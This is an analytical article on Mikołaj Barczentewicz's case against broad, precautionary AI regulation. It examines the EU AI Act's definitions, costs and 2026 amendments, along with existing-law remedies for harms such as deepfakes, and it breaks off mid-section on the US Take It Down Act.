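# Mikołaj Barczentewicz's case against broad and precautionary AI regulation

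## Who Barczentewicz is and what the argument is about

Mikołaj Barczentewicz is a scholar of technology law at the University of Surrey in England and at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation based in Portland, Oregon. Since 2021 he has argued, alone and with co-authors, that the law should deal with the particular harms people cause with artificial intelligence instead of regulating AI as a technology. He has mainly criticised the European Union's AI Act, the world's first general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. The dispute is part of an older debate about whether to set conditions on a new technology before it has hurt anyone, or to leave it free and make those who cause injuries pay for them.

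### Career and writings

According to his ICLE profile, Barczentewicz worked as a web developer and information architect before practising EU, competition, pharmaceutical and constitutional law in Warsaw. He then studied at Oxford. His website lists his 2020 doctoral thesis as *Constitutional Change and the Rule of Recognition*. The "rule of recognition" is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for the shared practice by which officials identify what counts as law. Barczentewicz joined the University of Surrey in 2017, where he is now an associate professor and research director of the Law and Technology Hub. His courses include one on the ethics and regulation of AI.

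Some of this academic work resembles his argument about AI. The abstracts on the University of Surrey's page *Dr Mikolaj Barczentewicz* include one for a paper on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that useful rules often grow out of many people's practice without anyone designing them. Barczentewicz uses that idea in part to interpret Hart's rule of recognition. Another paper concerns "maximal extractable value", the profit people can make by choosing the order of transactions on a blockchain. He argues that losses to some traders do not by themselves justify government intervention, because intervention has costs too.

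Barczentewicz's main writings on AI begin with *More Than Meets The AI*, published in December 2021. In it, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) objected that the European Commission's draft of the AI Act defined AI so broadly that it covered most software. Benjamin Mueller was then a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published the report. In March 2022 ICLE (2022) announced a brief by Barczentewicz alone on the draft's definitions and bans. The fullest statement of the general position is *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout, Albrecht and colleagues, 2023), submitted in June 2023 in answer to a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. Barczentewicz is one of the response's six authors, so its claims belong to the group.

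By 2026 Barczentewicz had turned to access to computing power. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, opposed rules that would shut non-European cloud providers out of European markets. A few weeks later, ICLE's *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack* addressed the Commission's proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act. In a post about that second brief, Truth on the Market's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*, he urged Europe to remove legal barriers and build serious computing capacity of its own. *The Archives*, the same blog's list of his posts, has a dozen recent titles on cloud policy, data protection, AI assistants and age checks for children, but none on the AI Act. His detailed criticism of that law dates from 2021 to 2023, when it was still a draft.

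### The two organisations and their money

ICLE works in law and economics, which studies the incentives that legal rules create and compares the rules' costs with their benefits. Its founder and president, Geoffrey Manne, also co-wrote the 2023 submission, which has six authors. According to a note in Barczentewicz's May 2026 brief, ICLE has received money from "numerous companies and individuals", including firms whose interests align with the ideas in its publications and firms whose interests conflict with them. The support is general and unrestricted unless a publication mentions otherwise. The note names no donors, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the money comes from companies that the AI Act regulates.

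The Center for Data Innovation has staff in Washington and Brussels and promotes policies meant to increase the benefits of "data-driven innovation". It belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit think tank. The description of the Center at the end of the 2021 report contains nothing about funding. Barczentewicz's tie to the Center looks slight, because ITIF's *Publications* page lists that report as his only work there.

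### The general argument

Under this argument, a lawmaker should first identify the harm, including what someone stands to lose and through whose act, and then ask whether existing law already covers it. If a company turns down job applicants because of their race, discrimination law applies whether the company used a machine-learning model, a spreadsheet or a manager's hunch. The legislature should add a rule only if a gap remains, and should choose the one that closes it at the lowest cost. Stout and colleagues set out the order of these steps, reserving new controls for new kinds of harm and for concerns outside existing legal regimes. The emphasis on cost is strongest in Barczentewicz and Mueller, who asked which specific ills the AI Act was supposed to remedy and whether a less costly law could do the same. They added that pointing out the costs of one enormous law is not an argument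 against regulation as such. In the 2026 brief, Barczentewicz applies the same preference to cloud computing, arguing that data-protection law, national-security exceptions and procurement rules serve Europe better than a ban based on a provider's nationality.

This order of steps puts the burden on whoever wants a new rule. It also works better for harms that people have already observed, or can at least describe, than for harms nobody has seen yet. Much of his disagreement with his critics is about how many of AI's dangers belong to the second group.

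### Rules before the fact and liability after it

*Ex ante* regulation is a set of rules that a business must meet before it sells or uses a product. *Ex post* liability is legal responsibility for harm that has already occurred, usually met by paying damages.

A restaurant is subject to both ex ante regulation, such as a requirement that an inspector approve the kitchen before the first meal, and ex post liability, such as a lawsuit by a diner who falls ill from bad shellfish. The inspection costs every restaurant something, including those that would never have made anyone ill, and may delay the opening by weeks. The lawsuit costs nothing until something goes wrong, and the prospect of it gives the cook a reason to be careful. But liability works only if the diner can prove which meal caused the illness and the restaurant can pay, and damages do not help a diner who has died.

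Barczentewicz and Mueller objected to the AI Act as an ex ante law. They argued that earlier technologies reached the market first and then faced rules written for identifiable problems, whereas companies would now have to satisfy untested rules before releasing anything. The 2023 submission instead suggested that the US agency study how strict liability or product liability might work for AI. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

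### Precaution and the two ways of being wrong

The usual justification for acting early is the precautionary principle, which holds that a plausible risk of serious harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. In its weak form, uncertainty does not justify inaction, but the regulator still has to weigh the restriction's drawbacks. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a version of this form, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to introduce the technology. The regulator keeps it off the market until they show that it is safe, whatever benefits people lose in the meantime.

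A regulator deciding on a new product can err by blocking something beneficial or by allowing something harmful. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), a working paper from Lancaster University's economics department, models this choice. It treats the weak form of the precautionary principle as a duty to count the expected losses from both errors.

In a simplified version, let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *H* the loss if the regulator allows it and it is harmful, and *B* the benefit society loses if the regulator blocks it and it is harmless. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *B*, and the expected cost of allowing is *p* × *H*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 10%, *B* is €20 million and *H* is €500 million. Blocking has an expected cost of €18 million and allowing has an expected cost of €50 million, so blocking is better.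 If *H* is only €50 million, the expected cost of allowing falls to €5 million and allowing is better, even though the probability of harm is the same.

In the Lancaster model, the regulator should block when the ratio of the first cost to the second is small enough and allow when it is large enough. In between, it should wait and monitor. One way to do that is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under official supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. This lets the company and the regulator learn more about the costs before either error does much harm.

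So people who accept the weak form can still disagree sharply about *p*, *B* and *H*. Stout and colleagues expected precautionary regulation of AI to forfeit very large benefits that nobody could yet specify, which amounts to a high *B*. For someone who thinks advanced AI could kill vast numbers of people, *H* is so large that even a small *p* may justify precaution.

### The AI Act in December 2026

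The AI Act is mostly ex ante regulation. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe its core as an extension of the EU's product-safety regime, with duties that depend on an AI system's risk tier. They also note that the Act contains no individual right of redress, so a person harmed by an AI system must seek compensation under other laws.

The strictest tier bans practices such as manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Karolina E. Romanowska, in *In Principle*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

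High-risk systems are subject to the strictest requirements short of a ban. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, for instance in hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing or border control. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must also show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements.

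Transparency duties apply more widely. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers and users of generative AI must mark or label certain artificial content, including deepfakes.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The chapter was added late and, as Kaminski and Selbst point out, departs from the Act's product-safety framework. The drafts that Barczentewicz criticised in 2021 and 2022 did not contain it in anything like its final form. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission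 has been able to enforce the chapter by demanding information, evaluating models itself, ordering providers to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the timetable in the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported that the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a negotiating position that set fixed new dates for high-risk systems, so that standards and official guidance could be ready in time. The final text kept those dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

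| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | No change for new systems; partly later for systems already on the market |
| New ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | – | 2 December 2026 |
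| At least one sandbox in each member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, by use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, as safety components of products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also changed some of the substance, taking a modest step towards relying on existing law first. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), machinery now falls mainly under its own sectoral law, and the Commission may switch off particular provisions of the AI Act for products whose existing safety rules protect people at least as well.

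Critics attacked the amendment from opposite sides. The digital-rights network EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), urged members of the Parliament to reject it as deregulation that weakened the Act's protections before they had begun to apply. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had mostly given itself more time. The European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that would give companies a predictable way to comply, so a company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives.

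Barczentewicz and Mueller expected the Act's high-risk duties to do the most economic damage, but because of the delay, those duties do not bind any company until December 2027. Estimates of their cost, whether from the Act's opponents or from the Commission, are therefore still forecasts.

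## The EU AI Act: what it covers and what it costs

The cost of the AI Act depends first on how much software counts as AI. Barczentewicz and Mueller objected that the 2021 draft defined AI so broadly that it covered nearly all software. The final Act defines AI more narrowly, so some of their objections no longer apply. Their cost figures were disputed from the start.

### The 2021 definition

Under the Commission's draft of April 2021, software was an AI system if it passed two tests. Its developer had to have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and the software had to be able to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people had set. The list had three parts:

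- (a) machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists have written down;
- (c) statistical approaches, and methods of search and optimisation.

Barczentewicz and Mueller thought neither test excluded much. The test about outputs ruled out only software that produced nothing or that no human had designed. Part (b) of the list could cover almost any program, since almost any program follows some kind of logic, and part (c) extended to basic linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The Commission had wanted a definition that new techniques would not make obsolete. Barczentewicz and Mueller agreed that this might be a valuable goal, but complained that the drafters had not acknowledged the tradeoff.

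The heaviest costs came when someone used the software for a purpose on the draft's high-risk list. In their main example, a school writes a small Excel macro to help with admissions:

1. The macro compares an applicant's postcode with a column of postcodes in the school's catchment area. This is a logical rule, so it falls under part (b) of the list.
2. The macro reports whether the applicant lives in the area. That is an output for an objective that people set, so the macro is an AI system.
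3. The draft's high-risk list included AI systems for determining access to education, so the macro is a high-risk system.

In *EU's Compromise AI Legislation Remains Fundamentally Flawed*, Barczentewicz (2022) set out what the school would then have to do. It would need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and maintaining the macro. It would also have to write technical documentation, keep logs, conduct a conformity assessment, issue an "EU declaration of conformity" and register the macro in an EU database. A school that applied the same catchment rule with a paper map would have none of these duties, although the rule would be just as fair or unfair to applicants.

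The report's road-pricing example is weaker. A city uses a regression model, fed with number-plate readings, sensor data and bus locations, to charge drivers by vehicle, time and area and to adjust its traffic lights. London has had road pricing since 2003, and few people would call it AI. The model did meet the draft's definition of AI. But by Barczentewicz and Mueller's account, the high-risk category covered critical infrastructure only where the system could endanger life and health, so it might include controlling traffic lights but would not include calculating a toll.

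Other readers also found the draft very broad. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Impact of the new EU AI regulation on financial sector firms* (2021), advised that firms might have to assume that the definition covered a very wide range of software. A broad definition could reduce protection as well as raise costs. A University of Aberdeen response to the draft pointed out that if the Act fully harmonised the rules for everything within its scope, member states could lose the power to pass stricter laws on systems that were not high-risk, for which the draft had only very light rules.

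The campaign groups Access Now and AlgorithmWatch wanted a broad Act and criticised governments that were pushing for a narrower text. Renda and Engler, in *What's in a name?*, also favoured a broad definition, with an AI Office that would have wide freedom to adapt the Act to particular sectors and uses. That would avoid gaps in the law, but companies would have to wait for the office's decisions to learn what they had to do.

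### What the final definition excludes

In November 2021 the EU's member states proposed redefining an AI system as one that "infers how to achieve a given set of human-defined objectives" through learning, reasoning or modelling. Barczentewicz objected that the text still relied on the unchanged list in Annex I, and that a court could say any rule-based program "reasons". He also suspected that lawmakers had science-fiction machines in mind but were writing rules that could only ever apply to "the equivalent of Excel spreadsheets at scale". He wrote that nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the spreadsheet comparison poorly describes the large language models that the Act now covers.

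The negotiators later went much further, deleting Annex I and its separate category of statistical approaches. Under Article 3(1) of the final Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. The law firm DLA Piper's summary of an earlier draft already includes a version of that exclusion. In February 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that exclude basic data processing, such as ordinary spreadsheet software without AI features (*Text of EU Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence*, 2025).

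The school's macro is therefore no longer an AI system. A person wrote its only rule, and it infers nothing. Even if a court disagreed, the school could try to rely on Article 6(3), which exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The provider has to document why the exemption applies. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

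The city's system probably still includes AI, because software that reads number plates from camera images usually relies on machine learning. But the final high-risk list covers road traffic only where the AI is a safety component, so using it to charge drivers would not trigger the Act's heavy duties.

The objection holds only near the boundary, where it is uncertain what counts as AI. Suppose the school replaces its macro with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It fits the model to ten years of records and ranks applicants by their estimated chance of graduating. The model has learned from data, which suggests that it is AI. Yet the guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression as mere data processing, but do not make clear how far the exclusion goes. If the model is AI, it is high-risk, and the exemption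 in Article 6(3) does not apply because the model profiles applicants. The school could therefore have either no duties under the Act or nearly all of them, depending on how a court, which the guidelines do not bind, reads a few sentences.

Expert systems pose a similar problem. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined, but includes systems that infer from knowledge that people have encoded. The guidelines put early medical diagnosis programs in the second group. Human specialists write the rules in both cases, and the difference is how much reasoning the program does with them.

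Legislators elsewhere have not defined AI any better. Weitzelt (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 100 legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found most of them inapplicable, vague or too broad. A quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions that would include a sundial. This supports Barczentewicz's view that AI is a poor category for a law, although laws aimed at particular harms also need definitions, and terms such as "discrimination" have also led to much litigation.

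### The two bans

Barczentewicz's 2022 brief for ICLE also attacked two of the draft's outright bans. The first was on "subliminal techniques" that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. In the brief, as ICLE quoted it, he suggested that the drafters "may be conflating science and science fiction". In 2021 he and Mueller had pointed out that EU law defined none of the key terms, and that the purpose of advertising is to change people's behaviour. Read broadly, the ban could have covered news feeds, recommendation systems and games.

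The final text extends the ban to purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but narrows it by requiring that the technique appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that the harm be significant. The preamble adds that lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, which answers the fear about marketing, but the ban is still vague. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, called the set of forbidden practices ill-defined, and Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, found the notion of "significant harm" ambiguous. The rights group Liberties made the same complaint but wanted the opposite remedy, asking the Commission to define the terms so that authorities could enforce the ban, and to extend "subliminal" to any method that influences people without their awareness.

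The other ban was on social scoring. Barczentewicz warned that it could make ordinary risk scoring by lenders and insurers illegal. The final text is hard to read that way. The ban applies to private companies, but only where a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The Act also lists credit scoring and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, which would make little sense if it had already banned them.

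### Two narrower definitions, and language models

Barczentewicz and Mueller offered lawmakers two ways to narrow the definition of AI. Lawmakers could cover only "black-box" machine learning, whose outputs humans cannot understand or trace, or they could define AI by what a system can do. The report mentioned GPT-3, an early large language model, only as an example of text generation, which leaves open how each proposal would treat its successors.

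The black-box definition would cover large language models, because they compute each word from billions of numerical parameters and researchers can trace only parts of that process. It would exclude the school's macro and the city's regression. But because the definition depends on opacity rather than harm, it would also exclude some harmful systems. A bank could treat applicants unfairly by using a simple scoring formula that anyone can read, and the Act would not apply. Barczentewicz and Mueller conceded that the definition would also penalise systems that are accurate and reliable but hard to explain.

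The scope of the capability definition depends on its wording, and the report contains several versions. One covers any system that can autonomously make decisions affecting "the physical welfare of its users". That would include self-driving cars and systems that control patients' insulin pumps, but not language models that draft letters. It would also exclude hiring software, because a rejected applicant is not its user and has suffered no physical injury. Another version is meant to cover systems that learn by themselves, adapt over time and make human-like judgements, such as decisions about job applications. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so on a strict reading such a model does not adapt over time and would not be covered. The final Act avoids this problem by saying only that an AI system *may* adapt.

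A third version, from the US standards agency NIST, refers to functions "normally associated with human intelligence", such as reasoning and learning. It would easily cover language models, but it is hardly more precise than the text it was meant to replace. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that definitions by capability can make the law more precise, but they date quickly unless lawmakers aim them at a very specific problem. That fits Barczentewicz's preference for laws about specific harms better than a general AI Act with a narrower definition.

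### The €31 billion estimate

The best-known figure in the dispute comes from a report that Mueller wrote alone in July 2021, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. Five months later, Barczentewicz and Mueller relied on both the €31 billion and €400,000 figures.

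Mueller took the numbers from a study that the Commission had ordered for its own assessment of the draft. The think tank CEPS, which had done the study with two consultancies, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The study had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system. CEPS concluded that Mueller had probably multiplied 17% by a high estimate of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. But the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. The full 17% also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and most companies test their products for accuracy even when no law requires it.

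The share of high-risk systems matters most. If €31 billion is 17% of total investment, the total is about €182 billion, and the cost shrinks in proportion to the share that is high-risk:

| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Where the share comes from | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Low end of the Commission's range | €1.6 billion |
| 10% | Support study's assumption | €3.1 billion |
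| 15% | High end of the Commission's range | €4.7 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's estimate of the economy's exposure | €10.9 billion |
| 100% | Implied by the headline figure | €31 billion |

Every row still assumes that no company meets any of the requirements already, so all the figures are too high to that extent.

Mueller defended the estimate in an exchange that Tech Monitor reported, calling the 10% arbitrary and saying that sectors making up 35% of the European economy were exposed. The Commission and CEPS replied that the draft covered particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered software for admissions and student assessment but not for timetabling. They were right about the text, so 35% is a poor estimate of the share of AI systems covered. But nobody had measured the 10% either. As Barczentewicz and Mueller pointed out, the support study described the real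 proportion as unknown and dependent on the definition. The narrower final definition and the Article 6(3) exemption have since removed some systems from the high-risk group. The headline figure of €31 billion was wrong even on the numbers available in 2021.

The €400,000 figure is a worst case. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS supposed that Mueller had added a year's maintenance to the €330,000. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the estimate came from an expert on medical devices, who had assumed a company of 100 employees starting from nothing. The official said most companies that needed such a system already had one because of product-safety law. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff had left the expense out of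 the official assessment for that reason, and thought including it would be misleading.

In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson faulted the Center for Data Innovation, which they called a "high-profile US lobbyist", for treating the Commission's assessment and the support study as one source. The Commission had dropped some categories of cost that the study included. Haataja and Bryson also criticised the Commission's analysis and asked the Commission to explain several points further.

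Barczentewicz and Mueller's argument about deterred products is better than the one based on total cost. They wrote that counting the costs of existing companies misses the products that nobody builds because of the law. A medical device manufacturer may already have a quality management system, but two programmers with an idea for a hiring tool do not, and they may decide to make something else. Some companies had similarly said in the support study that they might avoid regulated AI altogether, and the study noted that the initial expense could deter newcomers while hardly affecting firms that had already invested. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) left deterred investment in startups out of the total because it could not be quantified.

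The argument is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't estimate the size of the loss. A missing product is also a loss only if it would have done more good than harm, and the Act is partly meant to keep some harmful products off the market. The Commission claimed that legal certainty and public trust would encourage companies to invest, but nobody had quantified that benefit either. Mueller answered that there was no evidence of a "trust gap" holding back European startups. In March 2024 Barczentewicz was more cautious than the 2021 report, saying in a statement from ICLE (2024) that it was hard to tell whether the final Act would have much effect.

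### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Because the high-risk duties have not begun, most of the newer evidence concerns preparation for them. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that work on standards, guidelines and interpretations was progressing slowly, and that many member states were late in setting up their enforcement authorities. A policy brief of the same title, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), adds that providers of high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed to comply, particularly when they built on open-source models. Interviews can show what kinds of difficulty companies meet, but not how common the difficulties are or what they cost, so the study supports Barczentewicz's prediction of legal uncertainty without confirming the 2021 estimates. The brief recommended clearer rules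 and a more sector-specific approach, which it distinguished from deregulation.

The delay in standards would have left companies little time to implement them. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, a company needs six to twelve months to implement one technical standard, and the European standards bodies were planning about 35. Most would have been ready only months before the original deadline of August 2026. The article called for an extension of at least 12 months, and the Digital Omnibus later granted 12 to 16.

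Evidence on competitiveness is harder to connect to the Act. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. According to ICLE's *Spotlight* (2025), Draghi blamed overregulation, but also high energy costs, fragmented capital markets, poor conditions for venture capital and a low rate of new startups. American companies received 61% of the world's funding for AI startups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. Draghi also found that 30% of large EU businesses had adopted AI in 2023, against 7% of small and medium-sized ones.

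The AI Act can explain very little of this. It entered into force a month before the report appeared, and even its bans did not apply until 2025. The prospect of the Act may have put off some investors, but a startup that cannot raise money across 27 national capital markets, or pays far more than an American rival for electricity, would have those problems without it. Draghi's figures do support the narrower point that an expense such as a quality management system burdens small companies most, because large ones can spread fixed costs over more revenue. ICLE itself described the evidence that the EU's recent digital laws harm startups as "anecdotal". It cited a survey by the payments company Stripe in which 83% of startups thought that policymaking favoured established firms, but the survey measured opinion about EU policy in general.

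Draghi's report nevertheless changed the politics. Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, called the Act's implementation the first big test of the new Commission's promise to simplify regulation. In September 2025 Draghi proposed pausing the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* complained that the Commission's simplification bills cut reporting duties and extended deadlines without reopening the substance of the laws. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), writing for the trade association DIGITALEUROPE in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, argued that makers of machinery and medical devices already had to follow safety rules, and that no evidence of harm justified more.

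The machinery makers got most of what they wanted in the Omnibus. Otherwise, the amendment kept the Act's structure and risk-based approach, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?*, De Gregorio and Ruschemeier see the wider Omnibus reform as a shift from protecting rights towards competitiveness and efficiency. Barczentewicz does not appear to have written about the changes to the AI Act. They leave the definition of an AI system as it was, so the school with the logistic regression still has to work out whether its model is an AI system, and has until December 2027 to do so.

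## Using existing law against specific harms

In their June 2023 submission to the US government, Stout and colleagues preferred to address deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) through existing law and saw no need for new legislation. Legislators in the United States and the EU have since passed laws on sexual deepfakes.

### Why there should be no "law of AI"

The submission warns against "regulatory overaggregation", its term for grouping unlike technologies and harms under one legal category. Lawmakers who do this focus on the label and overlook the differences. For example, a chatbot and a film recommender both count as AI, but they work differently and can hurt people in different ways.

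The submission uses privacy law as a cautionary example. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described a right to privacy that resembled a property right in one's own image and personal information. Stout and colleagues think this suits a public figure who wants to control publicity, but misses many of the harms other people suffer. A person whose former partner posts intimate pictures suffers distress and a damaged reputation, and a person whose phone location reaches a bounty hunter may be in physical danger. Stout and colleagues prefer the model of intellectual property, where the United States has separate statutes for copyright, patents and trademarks, and judges borrow ideas from one field for another when useful.

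The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a well-known version of this argument in 1996, when he compared a "law of cyberspace" to a "law of the horse". He argued that a course on horses could collect cases about horse sales, kicks and races, but students would learn more from general courses on contracts and injuries. Stout and colleagues apply the comparison to AI. They also cite the Obama administration's 2011 decision to regulate nanotechnology by application, because it was not really a single technology.

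The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied to Easterbrook in 1999 that cyberspace did offer a general lesson, because software design limits what people can do much as law does. A similar argument can be made about AI. A rejected borrower and a rejected job applicant may both face a model whose output nobody can fully explain, so a duty to keep records could help both of them prove discrimination. Copyright also covers novels, photographs and software in one statute, because unauthorised copying harms the creators of all three. Grouping different cases under one law is therefore sometimes useful, and the submission offers no rule for deciding how much grouping is too much.

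### Cameras, video recorders and throwing stars

Stout and colleagues ask readers to imagine that someone has just invented the camera. Lawmakers could think of many ways to misuse it, but a single accountability framework for all cameras would be absurd. Laws against secret filming and burglary already deal with people who misuse cameras. They apply the same reasoning to predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime. If the police could get 80% of the results from a spreadsheet, a ban on AI would leave most of the practice in place.

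Stout and colleagues take their legal precedent from the US Supreme Court's 1984 *Betamax* ruling. Copyright owners had sued Sony because some customers used its Betamax home video recorder to infringe copyright. By five votes to four, the Court held that recording a television programme at home to watch later was fair use. It also held that Sony was not liable for its customers' infringements, because the recorder was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Stout and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should weigh a technology's likely lawful uses against its harmful ones before restricting it. They accept that some tools fail this test, such as throwing stars and switchblades, which many jurisdictions ban. Chemicals that could poison someone, however, remain on sale as cleaning products.

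Lawmakers later intervened in home recording more than the submission suggests. In 1998 Congress required makers of analogue video recorders to build in copy-control technology. To show that copyright enforcement continued, the submission itself cites the first prosecution under a 2005 law against recording films in cinemas. Both measures were narrow, so they fit the authors' preference for small changes to the law. But they also show that general law often needed to be supplemented once a technology had spread.

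### Sectoral regulators and product liability

Even where AI causes a new kind of harm or raises concerns outside existing law, the submission would usually leave regulation to agencies that know the sector. A medical device regulator, for example, should require the same level of safety whether or not a device contains AI. The submission compares AI to chemicals, for which one US agency limits workers' exposure while others deal with adulterated goods. New statutes should be incremental and based on principles, so that courts can work out the details case by case, as they do in the common law.

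The authors were also open to strict liability or product liability for AI. They argue that when a product fails, customers care about the failure and who is responsible for it, not whether the software contains a language model. This is in tension with their advice to focus on wrongdoers and not innovators, because such liability makes developers pay. Distinguishing malfunction from misuse removes some of the tension. The developer should pay if a hospital's software recommends a fatal dose, but a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write persuasive letters is responsible for the fraud. The submission doesn't discuss cases in between, such as a chatbot whose maker could easily have prevented a common misuse.

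Sectoral regulators also cannot help much with a tool that belongs to no sector, such as an image generator, which people can use to make deepfakes.

### Deepfakes under existing law

Stout and colleagues describe deepfakes as the latest form of forgery and consider state bills against them unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. They have a good case where the purpose is fraud, since a criminal who clones a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother commits the same offence as one who imitates the voice himself.

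Sexual deepfakes are harder. Suppose that someone takes a New York student's photograph from social media, makes a pornographic video with her face and posts it online. The submission names five remedies, and she would have to bring each of these claims herself:

| Remedy | What it roughly requires | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The video makes a false and damaging claim about her | The maker labels the video as fake |
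| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The maker's conduct was outrageous and caused severe distress | Courts set a very high bar |
| Unjust enrichment | The maker profited at her expense | The maker posted the video for free |
| False advertising or endorsement | The video suggests that she endorses something | The video advertises nothing |
| Copyright | She owns the picture that the maker used | Someone else took the picture |

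The submission's example of an emotional-distress claim is *Howell v. New York Post* (1993), but the plaintiff lost. New York's highest court remarked that every such claim it had considered had failed because the conduct was not outrageous enough. A sexual deepfake is much worse than the newspaper photograph in *Howell*, so the student might still win. But New York's legislators were not content with these general remedies, and in 2020 they created a specific right to sue over sexually explicit digital fakes, which the submission's list omits.

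The student faces a more serious obstacle if the maker is anonymous. She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the website disclose the account details, but these may lead only to a false name or a foreign server. She usually cannot sue the website instead, because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most claims about what their users post. Copyright claims are an exception, and a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks liability. But she can make a copyright claim only if she owns the copyright in the picture, for instance because it was a selfie.

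Money is another obstacle. A lawsuit can cost more than most students have, and the maker may be a teenager who cannot pay damages. The lawsuit can also take years, and other people can keep copying the video during that time.

The five remedies also offer little against the developer of an app built to "undress" people in photographs, because the user chose the victim and published the result. Product liability fits badly too, because the app did what its customer wanted.

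### Two narrow laws

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. The student can therefore get the video taken down without knowing who made it or paying a lawyer, even though the Act does not regulate the apps.

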